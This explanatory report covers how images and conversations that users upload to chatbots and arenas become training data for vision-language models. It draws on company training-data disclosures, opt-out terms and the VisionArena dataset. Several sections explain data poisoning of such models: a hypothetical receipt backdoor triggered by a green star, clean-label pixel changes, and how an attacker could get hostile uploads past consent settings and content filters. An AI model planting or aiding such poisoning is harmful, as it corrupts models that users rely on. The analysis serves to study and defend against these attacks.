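# Images and conversations uploaded by users as training data for vision-language models

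## How does an image sent to a chatbot become training data?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, so a user can photograph a worksheet, a rash or a train timetable and ask about it. The service stores the exchange in a conversation log, which contains the chat's prompts, images, files, replies and ratings. Arenas, which are public sites where users submit prompts or images and vote between two models' answers, collect similar logs.

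Developers train new models on some of the images and conversations that users upload. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, reports that the company trained the model on data from users of its other products, including images. Nobody vets the people who send those images, and a few of them may want the model to misbehave. How much such a person could influence the model depends on what happens between the upload and the training run, and on which parts of the conversation the developer keeps.

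### How a model reads a picture

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple, open research model with three parts: an image encoder, a language model and a connector. The image encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each of which describes a patch of the picture. The language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It cannot use the encoder's vectors directly because they differ in length and meaning from the vectors it uses for words, so the connector converts them into vectors it can use. In LLaVA the connector is a single matrix, W. If Z is the encoder's output, the language model receives H = W·Z, a sequence of "visual tokens" placed in its input alongside the words of the request.

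Commercial models may be less modular. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as "natively multimodal" and mentions no separate encoder or connector, so the three-part description is more reliable for open models than for Gemini.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. The second stage was visual instruction tuning, which means training a vision-language model on examples made of an image, a request and a good answer. Suppose the image shows a restaurant receipt, the request is "What is the total?" and the stored answer is "The total is 46.80." The model receives the image, the request and the opening tokens of the stored answer, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the weights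 so that the token actually stored there becomes more likely. Over a whole answer with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the quantity to increase is

p(answer | image, request) = p(x₁ | image, request) × p(x₂ | image, request, x₁) × p(x₃ | image, request, x₁, x₂) × …

Only the answer's tokens enter this product. The image and the request affect every factor in it, but training does not push the model to reproduce either. The model therefore learns to write the answer when given that image and request. If the stored answer had contained 48.60, the same procedure would have taught the model to misread the receipt.

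Developers differ in which weights they update during training. Liu and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen throughout, so their examples could change how the language model responds to visual features but not the features themselves. Apple updated every parameter, including those in the vision encoder, during the reinforcement learning described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025).

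A single example has little influence in either case. LLaVA's second training stage made three passes over 158,000 examples in batches of 32, which is roughly 14,800 updates, and each example contributed to about three of them.

### LLaVA's data came from captions

Liu and colleagues built those 158,000 examples without any user uploads. They started from COCO, a public photo collection that comes with captions and bounding boxes (coordinates that mark where each object is). They gave the captions and boxes to a text-only version of GPT-4, which wrote the requests and answers. In one published example, the captions mention people trying to fit their luggage into an SUV, and the boxes locate a person, a backpack and a suitcase. GPT-4 used these to write a question about the type of vehicle, a long description of the scene, and a question about the challenges the people face. The full set holds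 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. The only human annotations the team added were a few handwritten samples for GPT-4 to imitate.

GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA data without seeing the photographs, which led to predictable mistakes. *To See is to Believe* (2023) shows LLaVA examples with wrong answers and addresses the problem by using GPT-4V, which accepts images, to write the data instead.

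Despite its errors, this method gave outsiders very little opportunity to tamper with the training data. An attacker would have had to alter COCO or its captions, and both existed before anyone thought of LLaVA. The curated data is still in use. *LoopVL* (2026) takes about 3.3% of its fine-tuning tokens from the data mixture of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor.

### Why developers wanted real requests

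Users ask for different things from what researchers or models invent as requests. Developers of text models found this first. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a text-only forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts from its customers. Of the customer prompts they categorised, 45.6% asked the model to generate text. Classification and closed question answering, both common in academic datasets, together made up 6.1%. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against a common baseline, while versions of GPT-3 tuned on two academic collections won 26.8% and 29.8%. The prompts do not explain the whole gap, since InstructGPT also learned from human rankings of its answers.

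*MM-Instruct* (2024) reports that training on generated question-and-answer pairs raises scores on established benchmarks, but the resulting models often fail when a user wants creative writing, a summary or an analysis of a picture. The paper argues that collecting varied requests from real users would help but is too expensive for ordinary research groups. A company with a popular chat product already receives such requests through normal use.

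For *LLaVA-NeXT* (2024), LLaVA's developers took 15,000 images and requests from people who had used their public demo, removed samples that raised privacy concerns or might be harmful, and had GPT-4V write the answers. They wanted instructions that represented what users would ask after release. The new 13-billion-parameter model scored 87.3 on LLaVA-Wild, a small test of open-ended requests, up from 72.5 for its predecessor of the same size. But the team had also raised the image resolution and added documents and charts to the training data, and the demo data made up only about 2% of the 760,000 fine-tuning examples, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the demo data.

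In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning the same base model once on 100,000 arena conversations and once on 100,000 LLaVA examples. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with pictures, the arena version scored 43.0 and the LLaVA version 27.9. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the requests, because the arena answers came from much stronger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Real requests plausibly make better training data, and developers clearly believe they do, but the published experiments do not separate their effect from that of better answers.

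### One receipt, from upload to training set

In a hypothetical example, a user photographs a restaurant receipt for 46.80 and asks a chatbot for the total. The chatbot transposes two digits and replies 48.60, and the user presses thumbs-down.

The sequence below is a reconstruction. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publicly describe several of the steps for their current products, but they do not give the complete order for images or say what share of uploads remains after each step.

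The first step is logging, which companies document well. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic collects photos and images and their metadata, which for a phone picture usually includes the time and often the place it was taken. In the receipt example, the log now contains the photo, the question, the wrong reply and the rating.

Next the company has to check whether the user's settings allow training on the chat. The rules are public. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), for instance, states that the company may train on content from individual users unless they opt out.

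An eligible chat goes through de-identification, the removal of names, contact details, metadata and account links from stored content. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google says it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to the outside firms that help review them. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it automatically de-links chats from the user ID and uses tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data. Removing the account link doesn't change the picture itself. A photo of a receipt may still show a waiter's name, a time of day and the last four digits of a card unless a later tool finds and removes them. It is reasonable to guess that developers strip the location stamp from the image file.

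Developers filter out material they do not want, and companies name the broad methods they use at this stage. Google DeepMind, for example, lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering for Gemini 3 Pro. A legible photo of a restaurant bill would presumably pass these filters.

The remaining conversations far exceed what fine-tuning needs, so the developer has to sample them. Little public information exists about this step. Ouyang and colleagues gave unusually exact rules for their text prompts: they removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most 200 from any one user ID, and filtered the training prompts for personal information. It is unknown whether the image pipelines of 2026 have a similar cap per user. A developer might well favour chats with a thumbs-down because they show where the model fails, which would make the receipt more likely to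 be selected, but this is also an inference.

The receipt still has a wrong answer attached. The developer can drop the example or relabel it by discarding the logged answer and having a model or a paid worker write a new one for the same image. Relabelling is well documented. GPT-4V wrote new answers for the LLaVA demo uploads, and OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT. Google says that its human reviewers suggest better responses to users' chats and that it uses the suggestions to improve its models. Developers can also automate the quality control. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a procedure in which one model checks generated answers against a known correct answer, and a second model then selects, from the answers that pass, those that people would probably like best. The report does not present this as a way to process user logs, but nothing in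 the procedure would prevent that use. The big companies do not say how often they relabel or how often they keep the logged reply.

Finally, the developer adds the photo, the question and the answer "The total is 46.80" to a mixture of perhaps hundreds of thousands or millions of examples from other sources.

### Four uses of the same log

The path above ends in an instruction example, but the receipt could also be used in three other ways, each relying on a different part of the log. Google DeepMind lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data among the types of data used in Gemini 3 Pro's later training. It also lists user data among its sources, but does not say which source supplied which type.

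Preference data record which of two or more answers a person preferred, or whether a person gave an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers use these data to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the scores to guide further training. Usually, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. An arena vote can be used directly because it compares answers. When a user gives a single answer a thumbs down, there is no second answer to compare it with, but a developer can treat the rating as a low grade or pair the rejected answer with a newly written one.

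Apple collected human graders' preferences on image-and-text prompts, trained a reward model on them, and used the model's scores in reinforcement learning. The graders, who were not app users, disagreed with one another on 20 to 30% of the preference data, so the signal is noisy even when no one tries to corrupt it. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that when a user presses thumbs up or down, it stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback.

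Reinforcement learning uses the receipt photo and the user's question, but not the original reply. The model being trained writes several answers, and a reward model scores each one. If the question has one right answer, a program can score them instead, in this case by checking for 46.80. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this way, all from customers and none with a human label. This stage can use little data. *LoopVL* uses 16.81 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning and 6 million for reinforcement learning.

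Logged conversations can also be used to test models. Chou and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 arena prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Testing doesn't change a model's weights, but the results can influence which version a company releases.

| Use of the log | Image | Prompt | Logged reply | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
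| Instruction example | yes | yes | yes, unless the developer relabels | no, though it may guide selection |
| Preference data | yes | yes | yes, with any rival reply | yes |
| Reinforcement learning task | yes | yes | no | no |
| Test item | yes | yes | not needed | not needed |

The image and the prompt survive in every row, and those are the two things that the user supplies.

### Poisoned examples

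Data poisoning means adding examples to training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker who wanted a model to misread one restaurant chain's bills could try to get several hundred photos of those bills into the training set, each with an answer that gives the subtotal as the total.

A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned training data that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Suppose every training receipt with a small green star in the corner is paired with the answer "This expense is approved", while other receipts have normal answers. A model that learns this connection will give that answer for receipts with the star and read the rest correctly. Routine tests would probably miss the backdoor because testers would have no reason to include the star.

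In both of these examples, a careful person could notice that the answer does not fit the picture. A clean-label poison is a poisoned example whose image and text look consistent to a person. The attacker pairs a receipt from café A with the true statement "This receipt is from café A", then changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, until the image encoder produces nearly the same vectors as it would for a receipt from café B. The language model receives only the vectors, so it learns to answer "café A" when a user shows it a receipt from café B.

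## Do developers train on users' images, and can users refuse?

A poisoned receipt can only do harm if a developer trains on users' images. OpenAI, Mistral AI and SpacexAI (formerly xAI) report in official documents that they trained named models on user data that included images. Anthropic reports only text in the user data it trained on. Google and Meta confirm that they train on user data, but neither singles out images when describing it.

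Most users can refuse to let developers train on their images, usually by turning off a setting that is on by default. Refusing protects a user's own images, but it does little to prevent data poisoning, because an attacker will leave the setting on.

### The European form

The best evidence comes from the summaries of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish if they offer general-purpose models there. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Companies must cover every stage of training, including later fine-tuning. In the section on user data, they answer yes or no to whether they trained the model on people's interactions with it, and whether they trained it on data from users of their other services or products. They then tick the types of data involved, such as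 text or image.

The Commission asks for little more than that. It calls the required information on user data "minimal" and lets companies report the total amount of each type of data, across all sources, as one of three very broad ranges. For images, the top range is "more than 1 billion". The Commission presents this as a compromise between transparency and protecting trade secrets.

Companies can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades the summaries. The EU's AI Office may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether a particular work or picture went into a model, so the answers are the company's own account.

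### OpenAI's "no" and "yes"

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began. OpenAI answers "no" to the question about interactions with GPT-5.2 itself, but "yes" to the one about its other products. For those products, it names ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and ticks text, image, video and audio.

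People use GPT-5.2 through ChatGPT, and OpenAI does not explain its answers, but the dates offer a likely reason for them. OpenAI gives August 2025 as the latest date for the model's training data, and it released the model on 11 December 2025. When OpenAI was collecting those chats, ChatGPT ran on older models and the public could not yet use GPT-5.2. A photo that someone sent to ChatGPT in spring 2025 would therefore count as data from another product.

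Other companies' answers mostly fit this explanation. Mistral AI also answers "no" and then "yes" for a model released in December 2025, with data up to July of that year. Meta released its model Muse Spark in Europe in April 2026, kept collecting training data until June, and answers "yes" to both questions. Anthropic answers "yes" to both for a model released in the same month its data collection ended, but it adds that it may train on the use of internal versions by its employees, who can use those versions before release.

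Another possible reading is that OpenAI treats ChatGPT as a product distinct from whichever model runs inside it. The answers would then be "no" and "yes" regardless of the dates. On either reading, the "no" should not reassure anyone who sends pictures to ChatGPT.

A more serious problem is that two parts of the GPT-5.2 summary appear to conflict. OpenAI's description of the training images lists public sources, partnerships and synthetic images (pictures made by AI), but doesn't mention users. Yet OpenAI ticks "image" in the section on user data. The tick is probably more reliable, because OpenAI made it in answer to a specific question, while the description is general and could easily omit a small source. But the same mismatch would arise if someone at OpenAI had ticked every type of data that ChatGPT accepts without checking what went into this model.

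OpenAI repeated the same answers and ticks, with nearly identical text, in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), from 29 July, and in its summary for GPT-6 Astra, from 2 September. In all three summaries, it writes that it "may use interactions to train our models" and then inserts the model's name. This is good evidence that OpenAI generally includes users' images in its training data, but weaker evidence about how it trained any one of the three models.

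### What five other developers report

Mistral AI makes the clearest statement. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states without qualification that the company trained Ministral 3 3B, a small model with three billion parameters, on user interaction data, and the boxes for text and image are ticked. The form also lists "user-provided content" among the sources of its images, so the two parts agree here. The document is dated 31 July 2025, more than four months before the model came out, but AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) dates the last update to 31 July 2026, so the printed year is presumably a mistake.

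SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated on 12 August to cover Grok 4.6, comes close to this. SpacexAI answers "yes" to both questions and ticks the box for images. It writes that the images "may also encompass" pictures from users and contractors, and it also lists images from posts on the social network X. These posts are also uploads from unvetted strangers, but they usually come without a question to a chatbot or an answer from one, so a developer would have to write both to use a post as an instruction example.

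In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (8 July 2026), Meta answers "yes" to both questions for Muse Spark and describes the source of the user data as "1st party services like Facebook and Instagram". It also reports that its image and video data include information from its products and services. This supports the claim that Meta trains on users' pictures. It does not establish that Meta trains on pictures people send to its chatbot, because the description would be true even if the pictures came only from Facebook and Instagram.

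In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated 2 July, Google states that it uses data from its users, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps", to train AI models. The summary covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which ranges from Gemini 3.1 Pro to an image generator. Google used the same sentence in its 31 July summary for Gemma 4, a separate family. Like OpenAI's statement, the sentence describes a company practice more than how any one model was made. It covers chats in general, and many Gemini chats contain photos, but Google's description of its image data mentions only photography, diagrams and illustrations and does not say where they came from.

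In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, Anthropic answers "yes" to both questions but, unlike the other developers, lists text as the only type of user data. It may use chats and coding sessions if the user sends feedback, reports a bug or otherwise allows it. Taken at face value, this means Anthropic did not train Opus 5 on users' images. However, Anthropic writes elsewhere in the form that its image data include "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", without saying whether users or others, such as paid contractors, supplied them. The company's privacy policy lets it collect users' images, so it could train a later model on them without changing that policy.

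Model cards, the documents companies publish when they release a model, add little. Google DeepMind lists interactions with the model among the user data for Gemini 3 Pro, but does not separate text from images. Anthropic writes that the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 "may also include" user data from feedback or bug reports, or data used with explicit permission. In its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI says that it trains on trillions of tokens of text, image, audio and audiovisual content, some of which may contain personal information.

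### How many images, and at which stage?

None of these companies reports how many user images it trained on, and the European form does not require it. The form's top range for images has no upper limit and combines images from every source, so a company that trained on ten thousand user images could fill in the form the same way as one that trained on a hundred million.

No company says at which stage of training it used users' images. The stage matters a great deal for poisoning, because a picture among a billion others in early training has far less influence than one among a hundred thousand fine-tuning examples, and reinforcement learning does not use the logged reply. Anthropic comes closest to naming a stage when it mentions reinforcement learning, but it does not say whether those images came from users.

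AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries that the group found and 46 models that it thinks should have one but for which it found none. It grades each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether someone can act on it). GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark each received C and D+, and Grok 4.5 and Ministral 3 3B each received C and C. The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, received A and A+, so the form itself doesn't prevent a good answer.

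The group also scores the section on user data separately. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's section about 45% for transparency and 50% for usefulness, and criticizes Anthropic for not listing the services from which it collects the data. AIAL's *Muse Spark* gives Meta's section about 86% and 100%. Meta's description is a single line, but it names two services, which probably earned it the higher marks. Despite the lower scores, readers can learn more from Anthropic's section about whether Anthropic trains on users' pictures, because the company lists only text there.

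Others blame the form. Open Future, a European think tank, argued in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the Commission had accepted broad ranges where precise figures were needed. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared the summaries he had collected and found that Google had answered only three of the six questions about sources. He treats the blanks as "not stated", which seems right. The summaries are self-reported, and nobody has audited them.

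### How to refuse

OpenAI and Google may train on a user's content unless the user opts out. Anthropic describes its policy as giving users a choice. The table lists the main terms for ordinary consumer accounts, as the three companies published them in 2025 and 2026.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Training allowed | Training allowed while the service saves activity, as it normally does for adults | User chooses, with the switch already on when Anthropic introduced it |
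| Where to refuse | Data controls in the settings, or the privacy portal | "Keep Activity" setting | Privacy settings |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training without the customer's permission | No training by default |
| Temporary chats | No training; OpenAI deletes them within about 30 days | No training; Google keeps them for up to 72 hours | No training on "incognito" chats |
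| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then about 30 days | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that reviewers have seen | Up to five years with training on; a 30-day period with it off |
| Images named as training data | Yes, in the EU summaries | Google refers to a sample of "uploads" | No, only text in the EU summary |

Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* refers to users who have "opted into" training. When the company introduced the choice in August 2025, however, existing users saw a notice with a prominent button to accept the new terms and a smaller training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked the button without reading the notice was opted in. Most people would not call that opting in, although the notice did more to inform users than an opt-out found only in a settings menu.

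The other three developers are harder to compare. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause under which Mistral AI may train on data from users of its free, Student and paid Pro plans unless they opt out. SpacexAI refers to privacy settings and opt-outs in its EU summary, and says it does not train on posts from X users who have refused. Meta mentions no way to refuse in the user-data section of its summary, while OpenAI, Mistral AI and SpacexAI each mention one in theirs.

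Google's search products have their own control, Search Services History, with a Save Media setting that dates from June 2026. A person who photographs a plant to search for its name, rather than asking Gemini about it, would find the choice there, since the Gemini setting may not cover searches.

A company can still store a user's picture after the user refuses to let it be used for training. Under the rules in *Covered Models*, Anthropic retains data from the use of its most capable models so that automated systems can look for harmful content. The rules apply wherever Anthropic offers those models, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Retaining data for this purpose does not by itself permit Anthropic to train on it.

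Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford made the broadest comparison of these policies in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (September 2025). They examined six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They coded each company's policies against a list of questions about data collection and use, based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies allowed training on uploaded files and on sensitive information disclosed in chats, such as health and biometric data. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats.

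The researchers write "appeared" because they studied what the policies permit and could not see what the companies did. A company whose policy allows training on photos may still discard every photo. The EU summaries contain little detail, but for images they are better evidence than the policies because a company must state in them whether it used the data.

### The feedback exception

According to OpenAI's help page on data use, if a user who has opted out of training rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation.

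Under OpenAI's terms, a ChatGPT user who has turned training off can still release images from earlier in a conversation for training by pressing thumbs-down on a reply. Suppose a woman sends a photo of a rash, then a photo of her prescription, and then asks how to store the ointment. If the answer is wrong and she presses thumbs-down, she probably thinks she has reported only that answer, but she has also allowed OpenAI to train on both photos.

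Anthropic can also train on chats that users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and its EU summary lists this feedback separately from the user's general permission. Google's terms for Gemini exclude chats from training while activity saving is off, unless the user submits them as feedback. Mistral AI's clause also makes an exception for feedback, regardless of the user's plan or whether they have opted out.

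Anthropic and Mistral AI make a further exception for content their systems flag. Anthropic lists chats "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" among its training data, and Mistral AI does much the same for material its automated moderation picks up. The obvious purpose is to teach a model or a filter to recognise abuse, in which case the developer would attach its own label to the material. Even if an attacker's upload is flagged, it may still end up in the training data for one of the company's models.

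There is a reasonable argument for the feedback exception insofar as it lets developers look at the conversation. Someone who reports a bad answer usually wants the developer to fix it, and the developer can't see what went wrong from a thumbs-down alone, without the question and often the picture. But companies could ask separately for permission to train on the conversation.

### Do opt-outs keep attackers out?

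Consent settings separate users by whether they are willing to share their data, not by whether they are honest. Nearly everyone who opts out is honest, because an attacker who wants a picture in the training data will use a consumer account, leave training on, avoid temporary chats and perhaps rate a response with a thumbs up or down.

This means that opt-outs slightly favour the attacker. Let H be the number of hostile uploads, B the number of honest ones, and w the fraction of honest uploads that users withdraw. The hostile share of what remains is

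share = H / (H + (1 − w) × B)

If 1,000 of 10 million eligible uploads are hostile, the hostile share is 0.01%. If half of the honest uploads then disappear and all the hostile ones remain, about 5 million uploads are left and the hostile share rises to about 0.02%.

This gives the attacker more examples in training if the developer draws a random sample of fixed size from the pool, because the number of hostile examples in the sample rises with their share. If the developer trains on the whole pool, the number stays at 1,000 and only the share rises. The last column of the next table assumes a sample of 100,000.

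| Honest uploads withdrawn | Hostile share | Hostile examples if the developer uses everything | Hostile examples expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Half | 0.02% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 |

When honest uploads disappear, a small attacker is more likely to get at least one image into the sample. With 50 hostile uploads instead of 1,000, the expected number in the sample is 0.5, and the chance that at least one is included is about 39%. If half of the honest uploads disappear, the expected number rises to 1 and the chance to about 63%. One picture would rarely achieve much, so this increase matters less than it sounds.

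The calculation leaves out training data that doesn't come from users. A developer that loses half of its user uploads to opt-outs can draw more heavily on the remaining users, which makes the hostile uploads a larger share of the final training data. Or it can use fewer uploads and fill the gap with synthetic data or examples from contractors, in which case the opt-outs need not help the attacker. It is unknown which of these the companies do.

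The developer's choice of examples can also raise the hostile share by much more than this doubling. Suppose the developer prefers rated conversations, honest users rate 1% of theirs, and the attacker rates all 1,000. The rated pool then holds about 100,000 honest uploads and 1,000 hostile ones, so the hostile share is about 1%, a hundred times the original figure. These rates are invented, but the mechanism is plausible, since rating takes the attacker almost no effort and developers can use ratings to find where their models may have failed. A developer worried about poisoning should care more about how it selects conversations than about how many people have opted out.

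Limiting how much each account can contribute would hinder an attacker more than an opt-out, which applies only to users who request it and so takes no effort to avoid. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used at most 200 text prompts per user, so an account that submitted 1,000 hostile prompts could have contributed only 200 of them. The attacker could get around that cap by opening five accounts, but this would take some effort.

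Refusals could improve security if they became so common that a developer decided the remaining uploads were not worth the trouble and stopped training on them, which would close this route into the model. Nothing in the companies' documents suggests that any of them is near that point.

### Opt-outs are still worth having

Opt-outs are still worth keeping because they protect privacy fairly well. A photo often reveals more than its sender intends, such as a face in the background, an address on an envelope, or the name of a medicine. When a user refuses training, fewer people and systems are likely to handle the photo, and Anthropic also keeps it for a much shorter time. A model also cannot memorise and repeat the contents of a photo it never trained on. Users should not have to give up these protections to dilute attackers' images, especially when the possible rise in the hostile share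 is only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

The protection has two gaps that better settings would not close. Only the account holder gets to choose, so a waiter whose name is on an uploaded receipt has no say. Turning training off also affects only future chats, and does not remove a picture's influence from a model that has already trained on it.

A stricter alternative is opt-in, where the developer takes no data until a user chooses to give it. ShareLM, a browser extension that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend released in 2024, lets people donate their chatbot conversations to open research. Donors can rate their conversations and delete any they want to keep private before the data leave their computer. Meta offers a commercial version of opt-in. Vercel, which resells access to AI models, describes a "Contributor" tier of Muse Spark 1.2 on which Meta charges substantially less per token and in return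 trains on the customer's inputs and outputs, which can include images. Vercel advises customers not to use this tier for personal data or client files.

This is better for privacy than a setting that is on by default, because contributors know they are contributing. On the arithmetic alone, it is worse for security. If honest users donated only one in a hundred of the 10 million uploads in the example, and the attacker donated all 1,000 of his, about 1% of the donated uploads would be hostile. A discount would also lower the attacker's costs.

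But unlike the developer of a mass-market chatbot, the organisers of a donation scheme have a reason to ask contributors questions. They can require a verified identity, limit how much each donor gives, and hold back new donors' contributions until someone has looked at a few. These checks are feasible for a few thousand donors but mostly not for hundreds of millions of chatbot users. Any security would come from the checks, and a developer could apply some of them, such as the limit per donor, to ordinary uploads as well.

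## What do public collections of user images contain?

Outsiders cannot see the pictures that people send to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so the best substitute is a collection that researchers have released. The main one is VisionArena, which supplied the arena conversations for the fine-tuning comparison described earlier. It contains 230,000 conversations between 73,000 users and 45 vision-language models, in 138 languages. Chou and colleagues, who presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, called it the largest existing dataset of its kind.

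Most of the requests involve reading text in a picture, often in homework, charts or screenshots. The researchers screened the conversations for sexual and violent content and removed faces and personal details, but they describe no check for poisoned images. The data proved useful for training, and the site it came from now lets developers improve their products with visitors' images.

### How Chatbot Arena gathered the images

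The conversations come from Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors could talk to one model of their choice (direct chat) or vote between two anonymous ones (a battle). Chou, Dunlap and colleagues announced in *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) that the site accepted images and had collected over 17,000 votes in two weeks from battles that included them.

VisionArena covers February to September 2024 and has three parts. VisionArena-Chat contains 200,000 conversations without votes. VisionArena-Battle contains 30,000 battles with the users' votes, and VisionArena-Bench is the 500-prompt test mentioned earlier.

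Before using the site, visitors had to accept terms that allowed it to store and release their conversations. Because everyone agreed to publication, the consent was broader than in a commercial chatbot. Visitors got free access to models that otherwise cost money, and they did not have to register, so the site had no verified identity for anyone. The count of 73,000 users is presumably based on something like network addresses or browser cookies, so one person with several devices could be counted as several users. By that count, the average user contributed fewer than three conversations to VisionArena-Chat.

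The site allowed one image per conversation. Commercial chatbots accept several, so VisionArena can't show how people use a series of photos, such as a photo of a rash followed by one of a prescription.

Some of the pictures came from a "random image" button rather than from users. The button offered pictures from five existing datasets of cartoons, charts, documents, paintings and photos containing text, and the user wrote only the question. These pictures account for about 15% of VisionArena-Chat. The researchers left them out of VisionArena-Battle so that the rankings would reflect what people choose to upload.

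Users also sent many pictures more than once. Chou and colleagues report that 62% of the images in VisionArena-Chat are unique, which suggests roughly 124,000 different pictures in 200,000 conversations. The button explains part of the repetition. People probably also tried the same picture on several models, since the site is for comparing them.

### What the cleaning removed

The researchers describe three automated checks and a procedure for complaints.

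| Stage | Tool | What it looked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the chat | Image detectors, including one for child sexual abuse material | Sexual, hateful or violent content | The site tagged and ended the conversation |
| During the chat | OpenAI's text moderation tool | Prompts that violate its content rules | The site discarded the responses |
| Before release | Google's Vision API, a commercial image-analysis service | Faces and identifying details, in images and text | The researchers removed the content |
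| After release | Reports from people who use the data | Sexual content or personal details that the tools missed | The researchers can remove the material |

The site applied its text check to all battles, but to direct chats only when the user had picked a proprietary model, because the model companies' usage policies required it. Direct chats with open models had no text moderation, which the researchers present as an opportunity to study what people write without a filter.

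A poisoned receipt like the one described earlier, with a small green star in the corner, would probably have passed these checks. It contains nothing sexual, hateful or violent, and the accompanying question, "Can I claim this expense?", breaks no content rule. Google's tool might have removed the picture because it found the waiter's name, but an attacker could crop the name out. A clean-label poison would have been just as likely to pass, since none of the tools was designed to detect pixel changes too small to see.

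Takedown requests would not help much either, because people who might report a stranger's passport would have no reason to report a poisoned image that looks like a harmless receipt. Even if a researcher removed the image, copies of the collection that others had already downloaded would still contain it.

Chou and colleagues also checked the quality of ordinary users' votes by having four doctoral students judge a sample of 516 battles. On a smaller set of 100 battles, users agreed with the experts 72% of the time when ties were excluded, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. This suggests that honest voters are fairly reliable as a group, but the students were not looking for hostile voters, and their sample covered less than 2% of all battles.

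The researchers also compared the questions in VisionArena-Chat with those in four benchmarks, to make sure that a model trained on the conversations would not already have seen the test questions. They used a model to turn each question into a vector and counted two questions as a match when their vectors were very similar. They found 47 matches with MMMU, the university-level benchmark, and none with two of the others. The same technique could in principle find a batch of near-identical hostile prompts, but the researchers did not compare users' questions with one another here.

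The 500-prompt test includes only English conversations, because the small research team could not itself verify the quality of prompts in other languages. About half of VisionArena-Chat is in other languages, mainly Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, so the team could not have read much of what it released, even with enough time.

### What people upload

To see what people asked about, Chou and colleagues automatically grouped 50,000 English conversations by similarity and had GPT-4o name each group. The largest groups include mathematical problems, code errors, paintings, places, tables, handwriting and memes. The researchers were surprised that most questions required the model to read text in the image.

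They then had a small Gemini model sort the requests into overlapping categories and reported how much these overlap in the battles, which lets us calculate the categories' relative sizes. For example, 24.8% of the battles that require reading text are also homework, and 86.4% of the homework battles require reading text. Both percentages count the battles that belong to both categories, so the number of homework battles is 24.8 / 86.4, or about 0.29, times the number of text-reading battles. The middle column of the table shows the result for each category.

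| Category | Battles for every 100 that require reading text | Share of the category that also requires reading text |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams and charts | 39 | 81% |
| Homework and exam questions | 29 | 86% |
| Captioning (describing the whole picture) | 28 | 46% |
| Humour | 19 | 66% |
| Coding | 16 | 80% |
| Creative writing | 12 | 42% |
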